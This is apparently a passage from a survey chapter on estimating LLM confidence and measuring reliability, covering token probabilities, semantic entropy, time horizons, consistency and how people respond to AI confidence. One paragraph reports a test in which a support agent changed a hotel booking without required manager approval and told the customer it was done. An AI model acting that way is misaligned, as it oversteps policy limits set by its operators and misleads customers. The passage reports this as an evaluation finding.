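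The third method is to ask the model whether its answer is true. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, show the model the question and its answer, request a yes or a no, and compute

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.18, the score is 0.72 divided by 0.90, or 0.80. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this kind of self-check in 2022 under the name P(True). As with verbal confidence, the model has to judge its own answer, but the software uses the probability of the verdict rather than the word the model produces.

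### Why a likely wording is not a likely truth

A token probability is the chance that the model would write a particular piece of text next. True statements tend to get higher probabilities because the training text contains many of them, but common misconceptions do too. The probability is also split between different wordings of the same answer, and it depends on the style of reply that the prompt makes likely and on what the model has already written.

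Self-ratings also depend on how an answer is worded. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five open-weight models prewritten answers and asked for the probability that each was correct. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, the models rated the standard form 0.114 higher on average than another correct form. Across all the questions, they rated a correct answer only 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong one.

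In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten confidence methods on 11 models to see whether the scores depend on what the answers mean. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much more the scores differed between conflicting answers than between equivalent ones. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, this gap was 0.25 for the self-check, 0.20 for the probability of the answer's tokens and 0.07 for verbal confidence. Most methods gave nearly the same score to answers that contradicted each other.

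A confidence score can have a high AUROC even if it ignores the answer. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues built a score based only on how hard each question was, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01. The simulated questions ranged evenly from trivial to impossible, which makes such a score look more useful. It would help much less on a narrow class of cases, such as children's doses, where difficulty varies less. Testers can check whether a score ignores the answer by scoring two conflicting answers to the same question.

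### Answer agreement and semantic entropy

Counting repeated answers avoids some of the trouble with wording, provided that someone first groups the replies by meaning. Suppose that a dosing assistant answers the same question ten times, with the randomness of its sampling switched on:

| Reply | Runs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "5 mg" | 4 | 5 mg |
| "five milligrams" | 2 | 5 mg |
| "50 mg" | 2 | 50 mg |
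| "10 mg" | 1 | 10 mg |
| "15 mg" | 1 | 15 mg |

Grouping the replies by meaning gives an answer agreement of 0.6 on 5 mg. If the software compared the exact strings instead, the most common reply would have a share of 0.4.

*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures the spread over all the groups. With p as each group's share of the samples,

H = −Σ p ln p

Here the shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so H is 1.09. It would be 0 if all ten replies meant the same and 2.30 if all ten differed. If the other four replies had all given 50 mg, agreement would still be 0.6 but H would drop to 0.67, because the replies would be split between two doses instead of four.

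Grouping the replies requires deciding which ones mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues used a second model to test whether two replies imply each other, and Xia and colleagues used GPT-4o. If "5 mg" and "5 mg twice a day" are grouped as the same answer, the result will overstate the agreement. Ten runs are also a small sample. If the model gives 5 mg 60% of the time in the long run, ten runs could easily produce four or eight such replies.

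### The same wrong answer every time

Comparing repeated answers can expose an error only if the model sometimes answers differently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan et al., 2025) examines errors that models repeat consistently. For each wrong answer, the researchers drew 15 more samples at random and called the error *self-consistent* if all 15 meant the same as the original. Semantic entropy detected the other errors well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for self-consistent errors was 0.46. It can fall below chance because these errors barely vary in meaning, while some right answers do vary, so the wrong answers look slightly safer than the right ones. Self-consistent errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones.

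High agreement among repeated answers is weak evidence of correctness on hard questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a test by Ding that sampled 50 answers per question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, GPT-4.1's answer was wrong 48% of the time even when more than 80% of its samples agreed.

Token probabilities usually don't reveal these errors either. A model that gives the same dose in 15 random draws must be putting most of its probability on that dose, in one wording or another. Catching the error generally requires information from outside the model, such as a reference text or a measured error rate on similar questions.

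### Which signal is better?

Researchers have disputed this for several years, but the early results conflict less than they appear to. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that chat models' stated probabilities were better calibrated than the models' own conditional probabilities, which they estimated from ten samples because the models' interfaces did not return token probabilities. They were in effect comparing verbal confidence with answer agreement, though people often cite the result as evidence that verbal confidence is better than token probability. Xiong and colleagues (2024) then found agreement among samples better than verbal confidence. Both studies used models that are long out of date, and neither result settles how token probabilities themselves compare.

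Kim and Kang show that the result of comparing stated confidence with token probability depends heavily on the text that precedes the answer when the software reads its probability, a detail many comparisons barely mention. They tested five instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters on four question sets, for 20 combinations. Each model answered every question once and stated its confidence in the same reply. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the right-or-wrong label fixed, changed only the preceding text, and had the model score the same answer again.

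| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC of token score |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.15 | 0.568 |
| The question, with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | 0.19 | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess, then "Answer:" | 0.56 | 0.722 |
| The original prompt, which asks for a guess and a probability, then "Guess:" | 0.73 | 0.757 |

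The AUROC of verbal confidence was 0.702 in every row, since nothing about it had changed. That is higher than the AUROC of token probability in the first two rows and lower in the last two. The better signal changed between the first row and the last in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only those where the 95% intervals clearly supported a different signal in each row, and in 13 going by the averages alone.

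The request for a probability had little effect. When Kim and Kang deleted it from the original prompt, the AUROC was 0.759. The instruction to answer briefly mattered most. A likely reason is that a chat model given a bare question tends to begin a full sentence. The probability of a terse "Paris" then mostly measures whether the model would open its reply that way, rather than how confident it is that Paris is the capital of France.

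The effect also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was much weaker on multiple-choice questions, where the reply is a letter whatever the prompt, and which signal had the higher AUROC never changed on those questions. Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long answers or models that reason before answering.

This largely reconciles their results with studies that favour token probabilities. Xia and colleagues told their models to give only the answer and read the probabilities under that same prompt. On PopQA the token score had an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.66 for verbal confidence, though on the science questions of SciQ the lead was only 0.68 to 0.64. Kumaran, whose comparison favoured token probability in models that did not reason first, read the probability of the option letter at the moment the model chose it. Both setups resemble the conditions in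 the bottom half of the table. When a model answers briefly and the software reads the score under the prompt that produced the answer, token probability usually ranks answers better than verbal confidence does. In Kim and Kang's data the average lead was a modest 0.055.

Anyone judging a claim that one signal is better than the other should therefore ask what full prompt the researchers used when they read the token score, and whether the same prompt produced the answer. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 published comparisons covering 15 methods and found no complete statement of this for four of the methods. Readers should also ask how the researchers combined the tokens, and whether they report AUROC as well as ECE.

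A deployer who edits the prompt of a live system has to set the confidence threshold again. The same answers had a mean token score of 0.15 under one prompt and 0.73 under another, so a threshold of 0.7 would reject most of them under the first prompt and accept many under the second. Recalibration doesn't carry over either. When Kim and Kang fitted a correction under one prompt and applied it under the other, the Brier score was 0.05 to 0.15 worse than with a correction fitted under the prompt in use.

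### When the model reasons first

Token probability is least reliable as a measure of confidence when a model reasons at length before it answers. As Kumaran's results suggested, the answer is usually fixed by the time the model states it, so the final token is highly predictable whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, had seven models answer more than 15,000 exam questions, once directly and once after reasoning. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in every model, with a larger increase when the choice was wrong. Some of the increase could reflect better answers, so they also looked only at questions where the model chose the same option both times. On those questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) still rose in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for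 GPT-4o.

Welch and colleagues tested the explanation directly, in models that answer questions about images. They blanked out every mention of the final answer in the written reasoning, then had the model score that answer again. They measured ranking with the *prediction rejection ratio*, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The token score's ratio was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Blanking out the answer raised it to 0.48, while blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

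Answer agreement held up much better. The next table gives the ratio for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures. The last column is for a version trained to reason.

| Signal | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Yes/no self-check | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Agreement over ten runs | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

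But when the same models had to name a pet's breed, a task where reasoning doesn't help, prompting them to reason lowered the ratio for agreement from 0.53 to 0.26. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* also reports that reasoning makes errors more consistent. Agreement can still rank answers better overall when more of the remaining errors are unanimous, but those unanimous errors are the ones to worry about in high-stakes use.

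One attempted fix uses the probabilities of the whole chain instead of the final token. DeepConf measures how strongly the model favours its top candidates at each token, averages this over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, and scores the chain by its lowest average. Mallappa (2026) tested this in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* on 8,000 chains from one reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Among chains for the same competition problem, the score picked out right answers with an AUROC of 0.585, but preferring shorter chains gave 0.715. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score's AUROC fell to 0.486, no better than chance. Longer chains tend to score lower because the model's confidence drifts slowly up and down, and a longer chain has more chances to reach a low average. The result may not hold for larger models.

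Reasoning tends to make verbal confidence more reliable. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found reasoning models better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. For a reasoning model, the practical choice is therefore mostly between verbal confidence and agreement among repeated answers, because the probability of the final token is a much weaker signal.

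### Access, cost and coarse scores

Developers often have no choice anyway, because several of the main closed models don't return token probabilities. Agreement between repeated answers works with any model, but the developer pays for every run. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) puts the cost of four samples at 4 times that of a plain answer, compared with 1.7 times for an answer with a stated confidence. Reasoning makes each run more expensive. Mallappa's reasoning chains for competition problems averaged 3,761 tokens, so 16 of them used about 60,000 tokens per problem. Welch and colleagues point out that the runs can be done in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of tokens.

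Few samples also mean few distinct scores. With four runs, agreement can only be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. This can distort comparisons between methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues ranked five methods by the accuracy of the answers left after rejecting the least confident ones, averaged over every possible share of rejections. Some researchers draw straight lines between the points they can measure, as if accuracy rose smoothly in between, and by that measure agreement came first. But a system cannot use the score to choose among tied answers, and when Merdjanovska and colleagues allowed for this, agreement came last.

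Verbal confidence has the same fault, and here token probabilities offer a remedy. When a model writes "95", it has also assigned probabilities to the digits it didn't write. Merdjanovska and colleagues use all of them:

score = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7, 8 with 0.2 and 7 with 0.1, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with 0.2. The tens contribute 63 + 16 + 7 = 86 and the units 4, so the score is 90 where the text says 95. (The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true.)

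They tested the method with Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks. On one of them, which asks whether a film review is positive, the model wrote only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its ratings were "95". Weighting the digits produced 630 different values. To get at least 98% accuracy on the reviews it kept, the system had to reject 39.7% of all reviews with the plain ratings and 28.1% with the weighted ones. The method needs only one run.

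Its benefit is finer thresholds more than better judgement. Across the four tasks the AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670, and the ECE hardly moved, from 0.235 to 0.234. Asking the model for its two best guesses with a confidence for each did better on both measures, at 0.689 and 0.202, and needs no token probabilities. (In these tasks the probability of the class label did worse than verbal confidence, with an AUROC of 0.623, so the usual lead of token probability is not universal.)

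*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives some reason to expect gains from combining signals. It finds that a model's internal state just after the answer explains a good deal of its stated confidence that token probabilities do not. But in Kumaran's tests, what the internal state added was mostly unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

### How far any of these signals can go

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that all such methods share a limit. They find that in published tests on realistic factual questions, AUROC is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, whatever the method. Semantic entropy, for example, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task.

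In one simulation, a well-calibrated model gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the system has to discard 52% of the right ones, or 390 of the 750 right answers in every 1,000. If users check the doubtful answers instead, 390 of those checks find nothing wrong. With an AUROC of 0.85, the system still loses about 28% of its right answers, and the loss falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95.

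The limit is a conjecture drawn from past results. Yona and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that models may lack the information to tell their errors from their knowledge. The 52% comes from one simulated set of scores, and another set with the same AUROC could lose more or fewer right answers. In Xia and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached a somewhat higher AUROC of 0.88 on PopQA, but only 0.75 on SciQ. The argument is about models that answer from memory, and a model that looks up its facts may do better. Even so, none of the methods that Yona and colleagues reviewed for knowledge-heavy questions came near 0.95, so it would be unwise to design a high-stakes system that depends on reaching that level.

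Yona and colleagues propose that we stop treating every error as the same kind of failure. A model should hedge when it is internally unsure and speak plainly when it isn't, so that "I am confident" means it would probably give the same answer if asked again. The user still gets the doubtful answers, but they are marked as doubtful. However, this only puts the agreement between repeated answers into words, so it also misses errors that the model makes consistently. A model that would give the wrong answer of 50 mg every time could honestly say that it was confident. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such cases "honest mistakes", which they think only more knowledge can fix.

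## Measuring how often the system is right

The signals covered so far all come from the model itself, so none of them reliably exposes a mistake that the model makes every time. Testers can find such mistakes by checking a sample of the model's answers against known correct ones. This gives a record of behavioural reliability, such as 900 right out of 1,000 drug-dosing questions. How much a user can learn from the record depends on how many questions the testers asked, which ones they chose and how they marked the answers.

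### Why one average misleads

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. The estimates were 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing code that serves models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). At those rates, a researcher who assigned equal numbers of both tasks would see 52% succeed, and one who assigned nine monitoring tasks for every coding task would see 74% succeed, but each coding task would still have about a one in four chance of success.

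Agents also completed longer tasks less often. In March, they completed 23% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 13% of those that would take four to eight. In October, they completed 46% and 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise may not be due to improved ability alone.

The dosing assistant from the first section could have the same problem. Suppose that testers sort its 1,000 answers by patient:

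| Patients | Answers | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults without kidney failure | 700 | 672 | 96% | 94–97% |
| Children | 200 | 168 | 84% | 78–88% |
| Adults with kidney failure | 100 | 60 | 60% | 50–69% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 88–92% |

The last column shows roughly which true accuracies are compatible with the results. A user with a threshold of 90% should accept the answers in the first row and check the others, but can't tell this from the overall figure. The overall figure also depends on the mix of patients. In a hospital where half the questions concern children and 30% concern adults with kidney failure, the same assistant would be right only 79% of the time.

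### Benchmark scores and time horizons

A benchmark score is an average over cases that somebody else chose, often because a computer can mark them automatically. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported continued rapid gains on tasks of that kind. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) finds uneven reliability even on elementary prompts.

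METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, is a task length, though it is easy to mistake for a chance of success. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. A model with a longer horizon can manage harder tasks, but it still fails about half the time on tasks as long as its horizon.

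METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that GPT-5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about 2 hours 17 minutes. But a user with a task of that length can't assume a 50% chance of success. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most real work.

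For a high-stakes decision, a 99% horizon would be more useful. METR doesn't report one, because measuring it would take many more tasks and a few faulty ones could distort it. Even the 50% horizon is imprecise. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, pointed out that the original test had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

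### Building a record from the user's own cases

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) hold in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence gathered under those conditions. For the dosing assistant, the conditions might be "doses of common antibiotics for children under 12, requested by ward pharmacists who give the child's weight", since "medical questions" would be far too broad.

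The testers then need cases like the ones the user will bring. The simplest way to get them is to draw at random from real requests over the past few months, leaving in the missing details and odd phrasing. Textbook questions are usually cleaner, and staff tend to volunteer memorable cases. A random draw may contain few of the rare cases that do the most damage, so Pan and colleagues advise testers to also test those deliberately. Testers should report these extra cases separately, or weight them by how often they occur in practice, so that they don't distort the average.

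Testers should write down what counts as right before anyone sees an answer. They need to decide how much rounding to allow, whether a correct dose with a wrong interval passes, and how to treat refusals. A refusal is neither right nor wrong for a user deciding what to accept, so the clearest report gives the share of questions answered and the accuracy on those. Unclear outcomes need a rule too. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 20 are unclear. Leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 75%, but the true rate could be anything from 60% to 80%. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, notes that the success charts in an earlier OpenAI report left out uncertain outcomes, and that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention.

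When a system takes actions as well as answering questions, testers should check what it did. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a Microsoft test in which a traveller asks a support agent to change a $1,450 hotel booking. Company policy requires a manager to approve such a change first. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, went ahead without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller the room had been switched. A grader who read only the conversation would probably have marked those attempts as successes. The test instead checks the booking records against the policy.

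Where marking takes judgement, experts should do it without seeing the AI's confidence or knowing which system wrote the answer. A confident tone can sway graders as well as users. It also helps if the experts write down their own answer first and if two of them mark each case independently. The testers can then report how often the experts disagreed, which matters because an accuracy of 97% means little if experts agree with each other only 90% of the time.

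Answer keys can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a customer-service test. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, the models' accuracy rose markedly and their confidence looked better calibrated, because errors in the key had caused some confident right answers to be marked wrong.

A plain count treats all errors alike, which can reverse the decision that a record supports. Suppose that 90 of the dosing assistant's 100 errors are minor rounding mistakes, each twice as costly as a check, and 10 are tenfold overdoses, each a thousand times as costly. The expected cost of accepting an answer unchecked is then

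0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.18 checks

so the user should check every answer. If all 100 errors were rounding mistakes, the cost would be 0.2 checks and the user should accept every answer. The accuracy is 90% in both cases. Rabanser and colleagues give violations of an agent's rules weights of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity, but they keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise keeps its measures separate, and adds that an organisation should set the minimum acceptable results before the test begins. That makes it harder to lower the bar once the results are in.

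### How many cases are enough

A record is a sample, so the true accuracy can differ from the observed one. If p is the observed accuracy on n cases, the *Wilson interval* runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, about 95% of intervals made in this way contain the true accuracy.

| Right answers | Observed accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
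| 11 of 20 | 55% | 34–74% |
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 76–99% |
| 190 of 200 | 95% | 91–97% |
| 1,900 of 2,000 | 95% | 94–96% |

Twenty cases are enough to show that a system with 19 right answers is probably better than one with 11, but too few to show that its accuracy is above 90%. Users tend to read a lot into records this short. With 190 right out of 200, the whole confidence interval lies above 90%.

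Showing that errors are rare takes many more cases. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of n right answers in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. Testers therefore need about 300 cases without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. If they find one error, they need about 470 cases. In general, if testers find no errors in n cases, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

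When an error is a hundred times as bad as a check, a system therefore needs 300 flawless cases of the relevant kind to show that it meets the 99% threshold from the 1 − c/L rule. When an error is a thousand times as bad, the system needs about 3,000. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% meets the 99% threshold, but it would get through 300 cases without an error only 22% of the time. Few organisations will have experts mark thousands of answers for every type of case, so for the most serious errors the record will often be too short to justify skipping the check.

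These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. Twenty questions about the same drug may all depend on one fact that the model has wrong, in which case they provide little more evidence than one question. Pan and colleagues give an example from self-driving cars in California, where companies report each time a test car leaves autonomous mode. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. When the researchers assumed independence, Waymo's cars seemed to be improving slightly, but when they allowed for the extra variation, they could not distinguish the trend from no change.

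Asking the same questions again doesn't lengthen the record either. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each extracted all 25 test claims correctly from technical datasheets in all three repeats. That makes 75 successes per model, but on only 25 different claims. By the same calculation as above, a flawless result on 25 claims is compatible with an error rate of up to 11% on new ones. Repeats are useful for measuring how consistent the system's answers are.

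### Whether it does the same again

Rabanser and colleagues measured how steadily 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic performed, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on the 26 valid airline tasks from τ-bench and on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files. The researchers ran each task five times under identical conditions. They also reworded each request five ways, simulated tool failures and changed the format of the data.

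Their consistency score has three parts. *Outcome consistency* is the (2p − 1)² measure from the first section, averaged over tasks. *Trajectory consistency* compares the agent's actions, and their order, across runs. *Resource consistency* reflects how much time and cost vary. With only five runs, outcome consistency is slightly overestimated, since a task on which the agent has a 50% chance of success scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

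Robustness is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. If rewording the questions cut the dosing assistant's accuracy from 90% to 81%, its robustness would be 0.9. This ratio can miss changes that cancel out. If rewording turned 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, accuracy would stay at 90% and robustness would be 1, even though 100 patients would get different advice. Testers should therefore also report the share of answers that changed.

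Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed on some attempts. They handled tool failures well, but many remained sensitive to rewording, the change ordinary users are most likely to make. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA did not. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and an AI model judged the safety violations.

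Later tests with newer models also show large gaps between succeeding once and succeeding every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the paper behind ThinkingBox, tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, running each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of all attempts but passed only 47.5% of the tasks every time, which works out to a 36% success rate on the remaining tasks. Qwen3.8-27B passed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. Training can narrow these gaps. Kundu and Milletari report that after 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, Qwen nearly tripled the number of tasks it passed in all 20 attempts and stopped changing the hotel booking without approval.

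Which model is better can depend on whether the user can check several attempts. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar code, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 would therefore be the better choice for someone who can get five attempts and test each one, and GPT-6 Astra for someone who has to act on the first answer.

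A system's average score can stay steady while its results on individual tasks change. In the same test, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score from run to run, within 0.4 points, but its results on individual tasks varied more than any other model's. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that the result changed on 18% of them for the steadiest model and on 46% for the least steady. The average score across all tasks hardly moved because improvements cancelled out declines.

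The spread of results also matters when a single failure has serious consequences. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports ten runs of GPT-5 on one task, with six perfect scores, three of 0.81 and one of zero. The mean is 0.844. An agent that scored 0.844 every time would have the same mean but would never fail completely.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two agents with the same accuracy can fail very differently. One may always fail on the same identifiable tasks, which its users can learn to avoid, while another fails on different tasks each time. This problem might disappear as models improve, because a system that is always right is also perfectly consistent. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives some support for this, since the most accurate of five OpenAI coding agents was also the most consistent. But Rabanser and colleagues reply that agents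 are still far from perfect on realistic tasks.

Consistency can't substitute for accuracy. If an assistant gives the same wrong dose every time, the error is easier for testers to find and for developers to fix, but until someone finds it, every patient given that drug on the assistant's advice is at risk. A record should therefore give accuracy and consistency separately, and a user should look at accuracy first.

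### From past cases to the next one

The user wants to know about a case that isn't in the record, and the next patient may be unlike most past ones. Testing can't remove this difficulty entirely, but testers can reduce it by dividing the record into finer types of case, as in the table of patients above.

They can also divide it by the AI's own confidence, as recalibration does, or by both at once. In the first section, the dosing assistant's "95% sure" answers were right far less often for patients with kidney failure than for other patients, so a prescriber who knows both the confidence label and the type of patient can estimate the chance that an answer is right much better than one who knows only one of them.

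The number of marked cases limits how finely testers can divide them. Dividing 1,000 cases into 50 types leaves an average of 20 of each, and 19 right out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 76% to 99%. Even for the assistant's 100 "80% sure" answers, of which 72 were right, the range is 63–80%. Some small groups will also look bad by luck. If 20 types of case all had a true accuracy of 95% and testers tried 20 cases of each, there would be a 79% chance that at least one type scored 85% or lower. Testers should choose the types in advance, based on where accuracy might plausibly differ, and merge those with too few cases. Statistical methods that pull small groups towards the overall average give steadier estimates, but they can hide a group that really is much worse.

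Measured accuracy may also stop applying when the cases change. If only the mix of case types changes, testers can recompute the average from the accuracy on each type, as with the hospital where it fell to 79%. That doesn't work if the cases within a type become harder, for example because users who have come to trust the assistant start asking it harder questions. The assistant also has no record on a new drug, and Pan and colleagues add that old evidence may no longer hold once the model, its tools or its reference data change. Experts therefore need to keep marking a sample of live answers. They should draw it at random from all the answers, including those that users accepted without question, because complaints reveal only the errors that somebody noticed.

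## How people respond to an AI's expressed confidence

A confidence signal helps only if users act on it sensibly. Most chatbot users can judge an answer only by its text, and experiments show that they do this badly. People do respond when an AI expresses confidence, but how they respond depends on the wording, what else they know, and whether they can do anything about a doubtful answer.

### Judging an answer from its text

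In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 122 people in the United States to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For comparison, the researchers computed each model's confidence from its token probabilities, using the option letter for exam questions and a true-or-false self-check for trivia.

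| Model | AUROC of token-based confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong, and on the exam questions they mostly erred by trusting the answers too much. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so their scores are out of date. The researchers also picked questions on which the models' confidence ranged evenly from low to high, which probably makes the token-based signal look better than it would in ordinary use. Most answers in ordinary use get high confidence, so the gap may be smaller there.

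Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations mislead. Once a model has committed to an answer, it may write whatever text best supports it, even if the answer is wrong. Training on human preferences may also reward persuasive explanations, because people tend to prefer long and detailed ones.

In a second experiment, with 179 other participants, length alone made people more confident in the AI's answers. Participants saw explanations of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Longer explanations did not help people spot errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest replies. A user who asks a chatbot to explain its answer in more detail may therefore become more convinced without being better able to judge whether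 the answer is correct.

A fluent AI answer can also lead people to answer questions they would otherwise have skipped. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

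The table shows results for participants who had no money at stake. "Declined" is the share of questions that people left blank or answered with something like "I don't know".

| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: saved AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
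| 3: as 1b | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4: AI answers shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

Across the last three experiments combined, accuracy fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it. People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as supplying answers to questions they would otherwise have skipped. In experiment 2, people's average confidence in their answers rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

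Paying for accuracy helped a little. In experiments 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In experiment 4, payment raised the accuracy of people who saw the AI's answers from 7% to 14%, but they still declined only 7% of the questions. Paid participants without the AI declined 39% and got 27% right. By these averages, someone with the AI lost about 39 cents over the six questions, and someone without it lost about 4 cents.

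The results show that people failed to notice the AI's advice was usually wrong. They would look different with a better AI, because it is sensible to stop answering "I don't know" when advice is usually right. The payments were also small, and film trivia is very different from professional work. Marcoccia and colleagues did not vary how confident the AI's answers sounded, so it remains unknown whether hedged answers would have made people more willing to say "I don't know".

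### What a hedge changes

In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the explanations also varied in wording. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of its token-based confidence. Participants' estimates rose clearly with each increase in stated confidence, so people take such phrases into account.

The researchers then used these data to simulate a system that hedges when it should. With p as the model's token-based confidence and two thresholds θ₁ and θ₂, the rule is

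- "not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "sure" if p > θ₂

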